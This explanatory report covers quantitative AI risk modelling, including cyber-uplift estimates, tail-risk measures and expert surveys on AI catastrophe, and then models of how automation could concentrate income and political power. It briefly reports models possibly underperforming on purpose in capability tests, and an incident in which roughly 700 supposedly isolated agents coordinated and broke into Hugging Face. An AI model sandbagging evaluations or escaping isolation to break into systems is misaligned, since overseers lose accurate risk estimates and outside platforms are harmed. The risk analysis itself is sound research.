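In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI published *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), which sets out one of the first systematic methods for turning AI scenarios into estimates of harm. The six-step method produces a risk model, meaning a chain of steps from a source of danger to a harm, with an estimate attached to each step.

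Analysts begin by choosing scenarios. For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues combined types of attacker, target and attack into 560 possible scenarios. They kept a small set that looked realistic, resembled past attacks, and seemed likely to change if attackers had AI.

The second step is to break each scenario into four factors: how many actors attempt the attack, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attempt does. Analysts can use a fault tree to split the chance of success further. Smaller pieces are easier to estimate and show where a defence would help most. But if the pieces are too small, each expert may imagine a different attack, and the combined estimate may describe an attack that nobody had in mind.

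Third, analysts estimate the risk without AI, mostly from historical rates and incident reports. A specialist then checks the figures. To test whether this check works, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities sent to one cybersecurity reviewer. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, but the test covered only one reviewer in a field with unusually good records.

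An invented example shows how the factors combine. Without AI, 50 actors each make 2 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success does $100 million of damage. That gives 100 attempts, an expected 5 successes and an expected loss of $500 million a year.

The fourth step is to pick indicators, which are measurements of an AI system that give evidence about the factors. Murray and colleagues used benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that developers use to score their models. Experiments that compare people working with and without AI would be better evidence, but they are expensive and their results go out of date when a stronger model appears. Developers can run a benchmark on each new model cheaply.

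The fifth step is to ask experts, because a benchmark score does not measure how many more attacks will succeed. Analysts show the experts a benchmark task and ask them to imagine an AI that can reliably do that task and all the easier ones, but usually fails at harder ones. The experts then estimate what each factor would be if attackers had this AI. Analysts repeat the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which links benchmark scores to risk. The difference from the estimate without AI is the uplift, the increase in a risk caused by AI.

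Murray and colleagues used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, learn how the others reasoned, and then answer again. For every factor, each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. Asking for the range and the confidence separately helps to reduce overconfidence. One risk model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

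Suppose the experts in the invented example give these best guesses:

| | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 50 | 80 | 1.6 |
| Attempts per actor each year | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 9% | 1.8 |
| Damage per success | $100 million | $120 million | 1.2 |
| Expected loss each year | $500 million | about $2.6 billion | 5.2 |

The expected loss grows fivefold even though no single factor doubles. A company that tested only whether its model helped attacks succeed would miss most of the increase. The table can also help in choosing a defence. Bringing the success rate back to 5% would cut the yearly loss from $2.6 billion to about $1.4 billion, while bringing the damage per success back to $100 million would cut it only to about $2.2 billion.

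The last step is to combine the estimates while preserving their uncertainty. Multiplying best guesses hides how unsure the experts are and often gives too low an answer. For example, an expert's best guess might be 80 actors, with a low of 50 and a high of 230. A common formula for the mean of such a range adds the lowest value, four times the best guess and the highest value, then divides by six. Here that gives (50 + 320 + 230) / 6 = 100 actors. Using 100 instead of 80 raises the expected loss from $2.6 billion to $3.2 billion.

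In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks a random value for each factor from the experts' ranges, choosing likelier values more often. It multiplies the values to get a total loss, records it, and repeats this thousands of times. One run might have 60 actors making 4 attempts each, with 7% of attempts succeeding and each success causing $110 million in damage, for a loss of $1.8 billion. Another might have 150 actors making 5 attempts each, with a 12% success rate and $200 million in damage per success, for a loss of $18 billion. The recorded losses show how often the total exceeds any given amount, and a regulator could compare that frequency with the highest it is willing to accept.

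Murray and colleagues take all the values in each run from one expert. An expert who expects many attackers may also expect them to succeed often. Mixing that expert's answers with an optimist's would make extreme outcomes look rarer than either expert's views imply.

### What the cyber models found

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from scams by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts for the Delphi study, and nine agreed to take part. These nine experts estimated uplift for only one of the models, which covers ransomware attacks on small businesses.

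To cover all nine, the researchers also simulated experts by having the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 make the same estimates in the roles of five invented cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher when attackers had the best AI of October 2025 than when they had none. It rose further when the researchers assumed an AI that could do every task in the benchmarks. Scenarios differed in whether AI helped weak attackers more than strong ones, and in how it raised the risk. In some, AI mainly led to more attacks, and in others it made each attack more likely to succeed or more damaging.

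In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the risk. One reason is that the simulated experts thought existing AI tools could slow attackers down or mislead them. Another is that the estimates without AI had long upper tails, which the simulated experts often replaced with narrow, symmetrical ranges, and this lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same. In the invented example, a range of 50 to 230 actors with a best guess of 80 has a mean of 100. If a simulated expert thinks AI changes nothing but gives a range of 60 to 100 around the same best guess, the mean drops to 80, and AI seems to have removed a fifth of the actors.

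Human and simulated experts can be compared only in the ransomware model for small businesses. Their probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times those of the simulated experts.

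It is hard to know which group to trust. The human experts sensibly became less certain as they imagined more capable AI, while the simulated experts did not. The simulated experts also sometimes gave less uplift for an AI that could do harder tasks, although they were told that such an AI could do all the easier ones too. But one human expert's estimate with AI was a third of the estimate without it, and another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty. The other eight models have no human panel to check them against. If the simulated experts' estimates are too low there as well, the published results understate the risk.

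Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions. They published the figures so that critics could say which ones they disputed, which is difficult when a report only calls a risk "significant". Figures can also be tested against what happens. One of the ransomware models predicts that attackers will attempt many more attacks each year once AI can do all the tasks in one of the benchmarks. The rise should be large enough for security companies to notice, so if it doesn't happen, the model needs fixing.

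A rougher alternative is to forecast total losses directly. In 2025, Americans reported to the FBI nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime, about twice as much as in 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert expects reported losses in 2031 to be $46 billion if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. These forecasts can't show where a defence would help, but they can eventually be checked against the FBI's published figures.

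### Where the estimates can go wrong

Multiplying the probabilities of each step gives the right answer only if each one takes the earlier steps into account. In the grid example, the operators miss 20% of dangerous commands. But suppose they have come to rely on the limiter's alarm, so that they miss 80% when the limiter fails. The chance of a blackout is then 0.4% a year instead of 0.1%, even though testing the limiter and the operators separately would give the same results as before.

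Murray and colleagues partly address this problem by asking for the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded. They combine the answers in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. Analysts can also use such a network to include causes that affect many steps at once, like an attacker's skill. Where two quantities rise together for no known reason, analysts can link them with a mathematical tool called a copula. Murray and colleagues left copulas out to keep their models simple. They also left out the likelihood that more criminals will attempt an attack once it succeeds more often, which would increase the uplift.

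Missing pathways are harder to fix. A standard model includes a "leak" term, the chance that the harm happens by a route missing from the diagram. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero, while acknowledging that they had not found every route. In the grid example, one overlooked cause with a 0.1% yearly chance would double the risk of a blackout. Murray and colleagues also favoured kinds of attack that had happened before, which leaves out new kinds such as attacks by an AI agent. They argued that new kinds would probably be a small part of the risk over the following 12 months, but this would be a poor defence for a plan that looks ten years ahead.

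Benchmarks quickly become saturated, meaning that the best models solve nearly every task and the benchmark can no longer separate a dangerous model from a much more dangerous one. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 20% on Cybench, one of the two benchmarks in the cyber models, and its successor Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55%. The experts' estimates don't go beyond the hardest task they saw, so analysts have to find harder tests and question the experts again. Neither benchmark tests how well an AI can deceive people, though several of the attacks depend on this.

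Scores can also be too low because testers failed to bring out everything a model could do, or because the model deliberately did badly. This is especially serious because it would lower the estimates in every risk model at once. Murray and colleagues expect that it would outweigh every other source of uncertainty if analysts included it.

### When the average misleads

As an invented example, suppose a country faces a 90% chance of no loss from AI next year, a 9% chance of losing $1 billion and a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion. The mean loss is 0.09 × $1 billion + 0.01 × $1 trillion, or about $10.1 billion. A finance minister who set aside that amount would have a 99% chance of having saved far too much and a 1% chance of having only about a hundredth of what was needed.

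As in the earlier example of the two advisers, the mean depends almost entirely on the chance of the worst loss, and a mistake in that number would not show up in an ordinary year.

Banks often use value at risk, the loss they have a given probability of not exceeding. The 95% value at risk here is $1 billion, because there is a 99% chance of losing that much or less. This figure is useful for planning for an ordinary bad year but dangerous as a measure of catastrophe, because it would still be $1 billion if the worst loss were $10 trillion instead of $1 trillion.

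The average tail loss, also called expected shortfall, is better for this purpose. It is the mean of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. In this example, the worst 5% consists of the 1% chance of losing $1 trillion and another 4% in which the loss is $1 billion. The average is (1 × $1,000 billion + 4 × $1 billion) / 5, or about $201 billion. If the worst loss were $10 trillion, the average would rise to about $2 trillion.

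| Measure | Worst loss of $1 trillion | Worst loss of $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $10.1 billion | $100.1 billion |
| 95% value at risk | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Average of the worst 5% | $201 billion | $2,001 billion |

Sometimes even the mean doesn't exist. Losses from some kinds of disaster roughly follow a power law, in which the chance of a loss greater than *x* is

P(loss > *x*) = (*m*/*x*)^α

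where *m* is the smallest loss and α is the exponent. If α is 2, exceeding a loss ten times as large is a hundred times less likely. If α is 1, it is only ten times less likely. The mean is α*m*/(α − 1) when α is above 1. With a smallest loss of $1 billion, it is therefore $2 billion for an exponent of 2 and $11 billion for an exponent of 1.1.

When the exponent is 1 or below, the mean is infinite. At exactly 1, losses between $10 billion and $100 billion add as much to the mean as losses between $1 billion and $10 billion, because they are ten times as large and a tenth as likely. Each higher tenfold band adds the same amount again, so the total grows without limit.

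Real losses have a ceiling, since there is only so much to destroy, but the mean depends heavily on where the analyst puts it. For a power law with an exponent of 0.5 and a smallest loss of $1 billion, raising the cap from $1 trillion to $100 trillion raises the mean from about $62 billion to about $630 billion. Past losses are a poor guide too, because one new disaster can cost more than all the earlier ones together. Nobody has enough data to say whether losses from AI follow a power law, let alone what the exponent is.

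SaferAI's method doesn't solve this problem. Its ranges show how unsure the experts are about the average, not how much the outcome could vary around it. Murray and colleagues say this probably underestimates the risk when extreme losses are fairly likely, and recommend modelling such losses separately. For the gravest decisions, Touzet and colleagues recommend drawing several risk curves instead of one. If the curves come from different experts, a minister can see whether the experts disagree about ordinary losses or only about extreme ones.

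### Asking people about catastrophe

The worst outcomes, such as human extinction, have no historical rates to start from, so researchers often ask people directly how likely they think these outcomes are.

The Forecasting Research Institute questioned AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with excellent forecasting records, in May and June 2026. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave these probabilities of AI causing one:

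| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progresses slowly | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progresses rapidly | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. Using the table's figures and treating the two scenarios as equally likely gives a 6% risk by 2100. Forecasters on both sides agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one killed that many people.

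A less extreme disaster seemed much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. Respondents most often expected that AI would introduce errors into critical infrastructure or that someone would use it in a cyberattack.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts, held in late 2025. For 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm within five years was above 10%, assuming organisations and governments took no new measures. The highest estimate, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

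These numbers look much more alarming than the Forecasting Research Institute's. The chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be over 85% if the 18 risks were independent, but they are not, because a single attack with an AI-designed weapon would count under several of them. The experts were also asked about a different set of harms. Saeri and colleagues counted as a catastrophe a million deaths, $100 billion of financial losses or a grave intangible harm, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. A recession could easily cost $100 billion without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of what experts believe, and caution that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line.

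The choice of average also matters. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, 1,321 answered a question about the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares this with answers from the audience at a Harvard event about the danger. Their mean answer to a similar question was 50.5% before the event, though people who attend such an event are probably more worried than most. Forecasters in an older tournament, cited by Saeri and colleagues, put the chance of AI causing extinction this century at roughly 3%.

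Estimates from individual AI researchers vary just as widely. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher put the risk above 10% after a colleague resigned over similar concerns (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) identifies him as Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment, and says he meant within the next decade. It also cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who said about 50% with no date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Williams and Hubinger may disagree less than it appears, since Williams assumed that governments and companies would fail to act.

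AI models' answers vary much less than people's. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the 2023 survey's question. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement is weak evidence about the risk because developers train their models on much of the same text, so the 241 answers may amount to only a few independent estimates. Answers from SaferAI's simulated experts, five personas of a single model, also varied less than those of the human experts.

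Some critics doubt that we can learn anything about the danger from such surveys. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Dietterich says he doubts that most respondents perform "a careful risk analysis". Mitchell, who ignored an invitation to take part, suspects that the people who reply are more junior or keener to be heard. The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. A survey that asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most found little sign of a fixation on existential danger, according to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. Those researchers may still have thought the danger was above zero, since a person can worry most about misinformation and still give extinction a 5% chance.

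The surveys measure the risk poorly, but they are good evidence that there is no consensus among informed people that it is negligible. For some decisions that may be enough. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* surveyed national security practitioners and found that 61% thought the probability of an AI catastrophe had reached or passed the limit they would set for continuing to pursue American leadership in AI. Someone whose limit is 1% doesn't need to know whether the true probability is 5% or 50%, but someone whose limit is 20% does, and has to choose a policy without an agreed answer.

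### Harm without an attacker

Murray and colleagues expect their method to suit biological weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation as well as cyberattacks, because these all involve an actor, a sequence of events and a measurable harm. They do not claim that it works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as labour market disruption.

The harm from mass unemployment can be measured, but mass unemployment could happen without any attack that might succeed or fail. Thousands of employers might each make a sensible decision to hire fewer people. People who lose their jobs then spend less, so other businesses lose customers and cut jobs too, perhaps replacing more of their staff with AI to save money. A fault tree cannot represent this kind of loop well, because an effect becomes a cause.

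This is a serious gap, because the experts in Saeri and colleagues' study ranked inequality and unemployment among the most severe risks. It was one of only five risks to which they gave a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm even if governments and companies took practical measures to reduce it. The financial threshold of $100 billion partly explains this, since 1.7 million people earning $60,000 a year would lose that much if they were out of work for a year. To estimate such losses, planners need a model of the whole economy, in which wages, profits and spending affect one another.

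## How income and power could concentrate if AI replaces most work

For most households, the economic worst case may be a boom in which companies produce far more than they do today but pay people for hardly any of it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the US labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, has stayed at around 60% for over a century. If AI replaced most work, people would lose their main source of income, and perhaps much of their influence over the governments and companies that now depend on them.

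### Three stages of automation

In a model by Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, production needs physical capital and cognitive work. Physical capital includes buildings, vehicles, robots and computer chips. Cognitive work is the thinking that directs them, and either people or AI can supply it. Output, *Y*, depends on the amount of capital, *K*, and the total amount of cognitive work, *S*:

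Y = (αK^θ + (1 − α)S^θ)^(1/θ)

Cognitive work in turn combines human work, *H*, with AI:

S = (βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω)^(1/ω)

The constants α and β weight the ingredients, while the exponents θ and ω determine how easily one ingredient can replace another. Growiec and colleagues make θ negative, which means that production requires both capital and thinking. For example, a thousand brilliant drivers can't deliver anything without vehicles. The value of ω depends on what AI can do, which gives the model its three stages.

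While AI is only a tool, ω is negative, so AI and people also complement each other. Better tools raise output, but people remain scarce, so wages grow along with the economy. AI's share of income rises for a while, then dwindles as AI becomes plentiful and cheap. The labour share stabilises.

In the second stage, AI can do some essential tasks by itself, but others still need a person. Workers crowd into the remaining tasks, which pay well in the long run because everything else depends on them. Suppose AI could do every part of building a house except the safety inspection. Adding more AI would not produce more houses than people could inspect, and inspections would make up a growing share of the price. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. The labour share eventually returns to its first-stage level, although this could take a long time. Individual workers can still lose badly, because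 anyone whose whole job AI can do will earn only what it would cost to use AI instead.

Once AI can do every essential task, ω is above zero and production no longer needs people, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. AI companies might collect most of the income at first, but they can copy their software onto any suitable hardware, so AI soon becomes plentiful. Chips and robots are then the scarce inputs, and in the long run their owners receive nearly all income.

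As an invented example of what could happen to wages at this point, suppose α is 0.4, θ is −1, and one unit of AI replaces one unit of human work.

| | Capital | Human work | AI work | Output | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| AI arrives | 100 | 100 | 900 | 217 | 2.8 | 1.3% |
| Capital catches up | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |

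When AI arrives, thinking becomes ten times as plentiful, but the number of machines it can direct stays the same. Output roughly doubles, and wages fall by 95%. Owners of capital receive 189 of the 217 units of output. If people won't work for so little, the result is mass unemployment rather than very low wages.

If capital then grows tenfold too, wages return to their original level, even though the labour share is only a tenth of what it was. A falling labour share therefore makes workers poorer relative to owners, but how much workers can buy depends largely on how fast companies build chips and robots for the AI to use. Growiec and colleagues expect this hardware to remain scarce compared with AI, so their model leads to an outcome closer to the second row than the third.

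### Why inequality would rise

Share ownership can be more unequal than the ability to work, because each person has only one brain but can own or inherit any number of shares. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues cite Trammell and Patel's figures for the United States, which are 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in public companies.

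To see how this affects overall inequality, Growiec and colleagues break it down by source. If correlations between the sources are ignored, the formula is

V = π_H²V_H + π_K²V_K + π_AI²V_AI

where each π is a source's share of income and each V is a log variance, a measure of how widely people's holdings differ in proportion to one another. The table uses invented variances and shares.

| | Log variance | Share today | Adds to inequality | Share after automation | Adds to inequality |
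|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human work | 0.5 | 60% | 0.18 | 2% | 0.0002 |
| Capital | 2 | 35% | 0.245 | 90% | 1.62 |
| AI | 4 | 5% | 0.01 | 8% | 0.026 |
| Total | | | 0.435 | | about 1.65 |

A household one standard deviation above the middle starts with about 1.9 times the middle household's income and ends with about 3.6 times as much. This can happen without anyone buying or selling anything, because the most evenly spread source of income stops mattering. Inequality might temporarily rise above its final level. If AI companies briefly took 70% of all income and owners of capital took 25%, total inequality would be about 2.1.

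The result depends heavily on who owns the capital. If capital were spread as evenly as skills, with a log variance of 0.5, the total after automation would be about 0.43, the same as today. Growiec and colleagues assume that ownership stays as concentrated as it is now unless governments act. That seems a reasonable starting point, but pension funds could spread ownership more widely, or rich families could concentrate it further by reinvesting more of their income.

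The formula also leaves out the correlations, which makes both totals too low because people with well-paid skills tend to own more capital. Its logarithms are undefined for a household that owns no capital, which is a serious problem when so many own none. Growiec and colleagues have another formula, based on income, that avoids this second problem.

Trammell and Patel argue that if automation becomes widespread, taxing capital may be the only way to reduce inequality. The best objection is that automation may not become widespread enough. In the second stage of the model, where some essential tasks still need people, inequality eventually falls back towards its old level without any new tax. So much of the disagreement about inequality is about whether AI will become able to do every task.

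### Income that leaves the country

Most countries will not own the leading AI companies, and many will rent their computing power from abroad, so some of the income that AI produces in those countries will go to foreigners.

Suppose AI raises a country's output from $60 billion to $100 billion a year. Before AI, workers earned $36 billion and capital earned $24 billion. Foreigners owned a quarter of the capital, so residents received $54 billion. After AI, workers earn $20 billion, capital earns $60 billion and AI services earn $20 billion. If foreigners own half the capital and all of the AI, they receive $50 billion. Residents receive the other $50 billion, which is $4 billion less than before, even though output has grown by two-thirds.

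A country's inequality figures could make this look better than it is, because the biggest winners live abroad and aren't counted. If residents owned everything, 80% of their income would come from capital and AI, which few people own. With the foreign owners, that share would be only 60%. Growiec and colleagues point out that foreign ownership can reduce inequality within a country, but only by reducing the country's total income.

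Growiec and colleagues leave out income that a country earns from its investments abroad. A small country with a large fund of foreign shares might do very well without an AI industry of its own. But a country with neither foreign investments nor an AI industry would depend on wages just as they were losing value.

### Reasons to expect wages to hold up

Wages could rise for years before they fall. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified version of simulations by Korinek and Suh, in which AI takes over one task after another until none is left. Wages grow at first because AI makes people more productive at the tasks they still do. They collapse before automation is complete, as too many workers compete for too few tasks. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, describe this rise and fall as a familiar result in models of this kind. A government therefore could not conclude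 from rising wages that workers were safe.

Wages might not collapse if AI's work always needed human checking. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, as summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 447*, describes an economy in which machines do most of the work and people move into monitoring and verifying it. This is plausible for decisions with serious consequences. But it protects wages only while a human check is worth more than another AI's, and it may not employ many people.

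Slow adoption offers more modest comfort. Companies have to reorganise their work before they benefit from a new technology, and productivity can dip before it improves. Growiec and colleagues think this is probably why AI's economic effects have been disappointing outside a few uses such as coding. Delay gives people time to retrain or retire and governments time to prepare, but it doesn't change the model's final outcome.

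Income could also flow to medical care, teaching and in-person experiences, where a person's involvement is part of what customers value, according to 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), a Chinese press report on research by Imas and colleagues. If a tenth of all income went on services that only people can provide, workers would earn 100 from these alone when output was 1,000, compared with the 60 they earned before AI.

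When Imas and Trammell appeared on the Dwarkesh Podcast, an objection came up that the human part of the economy could keep shrinking as a share of the whole. People would spend part of their income on one another's services and part on automated goods, but automated companies would have no reason to prefer services provided by people. When one automated company buys chips from another, none of that money has to reach a worker. This would not necessarily make people poor, but it would reduce their economic importance.

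### When AI systems learn to work together

Imas and colleagues at Google DeepMind think that looking at single tasks misses something important, because most production takes place in organisations. They distinguish competence, how well a worker does the tasks, from coordination, how well workers work together as their number grows.

Their simplest example has 14 people. Six coders score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and six writers have the opposite scores. Two coordinators score only 1 for each skill but are very good at helping others work together. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average scores in the two skills, so a high score in one only partly makes up for a low score in the other. A coder working alone has a competence of 2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 for each skill, so its competence is 5.

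An AI could outperform the average person and still do worse than a team, because people have different weaknesses and can cover for one another, while copies of one AI all share the same ones.

Coordination determines how big a firm should be. If *c* is the average coordination score, the best size in the example is

m = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

At a score of 0.75, the best firm size is 6 workers, and at 0.99 it is 174. Above 1, the formula no longer applies, because each additional worker makes all the others more productive and there is no best size. In a large enough market, one very large AI company can then produce more cheaply than any number of smaller ones.

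Wages can fall long before that happens. The figures below are multiples of the cost of running one copy of the AI.

| | Coder's or writer's wage | Coordinator's wage |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| AI matches the average person | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| AI is better than anyone at the tasks, but no better at coordination | 0.39 | 0.48 |

In the second row, all 14 people still have jobs, but coders and writers lose 30% of their pay because AI companies can make unlimited copies and drive down the price of what everybody produces. In the third row, the coordinators earn more than the experts because they can make a team of very capable AIs more productive. They lose this advantage once AI can coordinate itself. If AI's score passes 1, some coordinators become unemployed, while the coders and writers find work in a market too small for a giant company to gain much from its size.

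Job losses can be gradual or sudden. If people work alongside AI in the same firms, each firm can replace them a few at a time. If people and AI work in separate firms, people may all keep their jobs until AI-only firms become slightly cheaper, then lose them all at once. In a version of the example where people won't work for less than the cost of running one AI copy, all 12 coders and writers lose their jobs when AI's coordination score reaches about 0.85. This is well below 1, so mass unemployment could come before any giant company forms.

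Current AI appears to be some way below the threshold of 1. Imas and colleagues cite estimates that doubling the number of agents working together raises output by only about 40% to 60%, although these estimates exclude the value of finishing sooner. Consistent with the theory, AI has also reduced jobs and earnings on freelance platforms, where people mostly work alone.

Evidence from a cybersecurity test in July 2026 is harder to interpret. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated set up their own message board, and about 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Imas and colleagues present this as a breakdown in alignment among agents that were not tightly controlled, but it also shows that the agents could cooperate on a large scale. A company that learned to direct this ability towards useful work might cross the threshold sooner than the productivity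 estimates suggest.

Imas and colleagues mention regulation, competition between AI providers and limited computing capacity as reasons to doubt that a single company would take over. But if one did, the consequences could be worse than in their model, where the threat of new competitors keeps every firm's profits at zero and customers benefit from lower costs. A real company that had driven out its rivals could raise prices and keep the extra profit.

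Imas expects AI's impact to appear in wages before employment or market structure. Finance ministries that wait for unemployment to rise could therefore miss the first warning. They would do better to track wages and ask AI developers how well their agents work in large teams.

### From income to political power

Unequal income would be easier to correct if the people who lost out kept their political power. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) examines a tail risk in which they lose it because human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Carvalho thinks the same technology could also bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

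Kulveit and colleagues explain how people could lose power without a coup or AI takeover. Governments and companies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need people's work and money. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator has to worry that the police will refuse an order. Companies need workers, who can strike, and customers, most of whom have money to spend because they work. If AI replaces people in these roles, they lose much of this leverage, even if they keep all their legal rights.

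Oil offers a partial precedent. Political scientists call countries "rentier states" when their governments live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens. These governments can often ignore the public and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Kulveit and colleagues fear that revenue from AI could do the same in many more countries, and that AI could also take over surveillance and policing, so rulers would no longer need to keep the police loyal.

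Income and power could concentrate without anyone intending it. A company that keeps human managers may lose business to one that uses AI instead, and a government may fear falling behind its rivals if it relies on slower human officials. Families may stop paying for an education that no longer leads to a job. Companies can then use their AI profits to lobby for laws that speed up the process.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on dividends or government payments but have less and less say in how the economy and the state develop. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Chin describes a similar pathway, in which widespread use of AI leads to job losses that leave people unable to afford to survive. Much of the protection would have to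 come late in this pathway, through managing how society uses AI and making sure people's needs are met.

The model of Growiec and colleagues can also represent AI systems coming to control their own income. The effect on people would be the same as if foreigners owned the AI. Inequality among humans might even fall as the human share of the economy shrank, which is a good reason not to use inequality as the only measure of harm.

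Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, draws a related worry from the history of technology. He divides workers into "networkers", who could work from home during the pandemic, and "caretakers", who had to be physically present. Motors replaced muscle in the caretakers' jobs, while electric communication made human brains more useful. This created a large, educated middle class that helped run big organisations and, Myerson thinks, may have contributed to the spread of democracy.

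AI could reverse this, because developers can, in principle, train an AI to do anything a networker does over the internet. Organisations would grow larger while fewer people directed them. Myerson wants countries to strengthen the local foundations of their political institutions before this happens. He also suggests taxing AI to subsidise education, since people and employers will otherwise have less reason to invest in human skills.

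### Could people keep their power?

People can hold political power without being economically useful. Retired people do little paid work, but they vote, and democracies pay them generous pensions. Norway was a democracy before it discovered oil and has remained one since. Both examples suggest that strong institutions can survive when a government does not need every citizen's labour.

The examples of pensioners and Norway do not prove that institutions would survive full automation. Pensioners live among workers who have parents to support and expect to retire themselves, and Norway still needs its people to run the country. Kulveit and colleagues admit that we have never seen a society that did not rely on human participation, so history also cannot show that democracy would fail in one. Norway's experience does suggest that good institutions are easier to build before the money arrives.

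Governments could tax the owners of AI and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that citizens would then depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on their taxes, so it would have more power over them than before. This is a serious danger, but Barak's argument that suffering voters would force their government to act also applies here. A government that has to win fair elections would still have a strong reason to keep paying. It is therefore critical that elections remain fair, which depends in particular on officials and security forces refusing to help a leader who tries to stay in power illegally. That safeguard would weaken if AI replaced these people.

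A different reply is that machines have owners, and as long as those owners control their AI, it will serve somebody's wishes and humanity as a whole will not have lost power. This is a good objection to the more extreme versions of gradual disempowerment. But people who own nothing would still be at risk, since a few families or companies could end up with nearly all the influence. Oligarchy and loss of human control also call for different protections. Spreading ownership helps prevent an oligarchy, but it doesn't help if shareholders of every kind have lost control of what their companies' AI does.

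Critics also question whether AI progress would continue throughout this process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment all assume uninterrupted technological progress. A slump, a wave of strikes or a popular vote against automation might interrupt it. Slow change at least gives people time to react, unlike a sudden takeover.

Competition between countries makes an interruption less certain. A government might hesitate to slow down if it expected a rival to continue, and a country behind the frontier could stop using AI without affecting the companies that develop it. Myerson concludes that the leading nations have the greatest need for caution because they will be the first to use the technology.

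## Identifying which people and countries would be hit hardest

The same wave of automation may barely affect one household and ruin another. Planners try to anticipate such differences by combining exposure and adaptive capacity with a third factor, sensitivity, which is how much a given shock hurts. Sensitivity depends, for example, on whether a family lives on one wage or two. Climate researchers take a similar approach when they assess who would suffer most in a drought. Planners can also apply all three factors to countries, and to disasters unrelated to jobs.

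### Two clerks with the same exposure

Ana and Ben are hypothetical payroll clerks who each earn $3,500 a month at the same firm. They are equally exposed to AI, and both lose their jobs when the firm buys an AI system.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Share of household income from the job | Half | All |
| Savings | $20,000 | $1,000 |
| Time to find another job | 3 months | 9 months |
| Pay in the new job | $3,500 a month | $2,600 a month |
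| Pay lost over two years | $10,500 | $45,000 |

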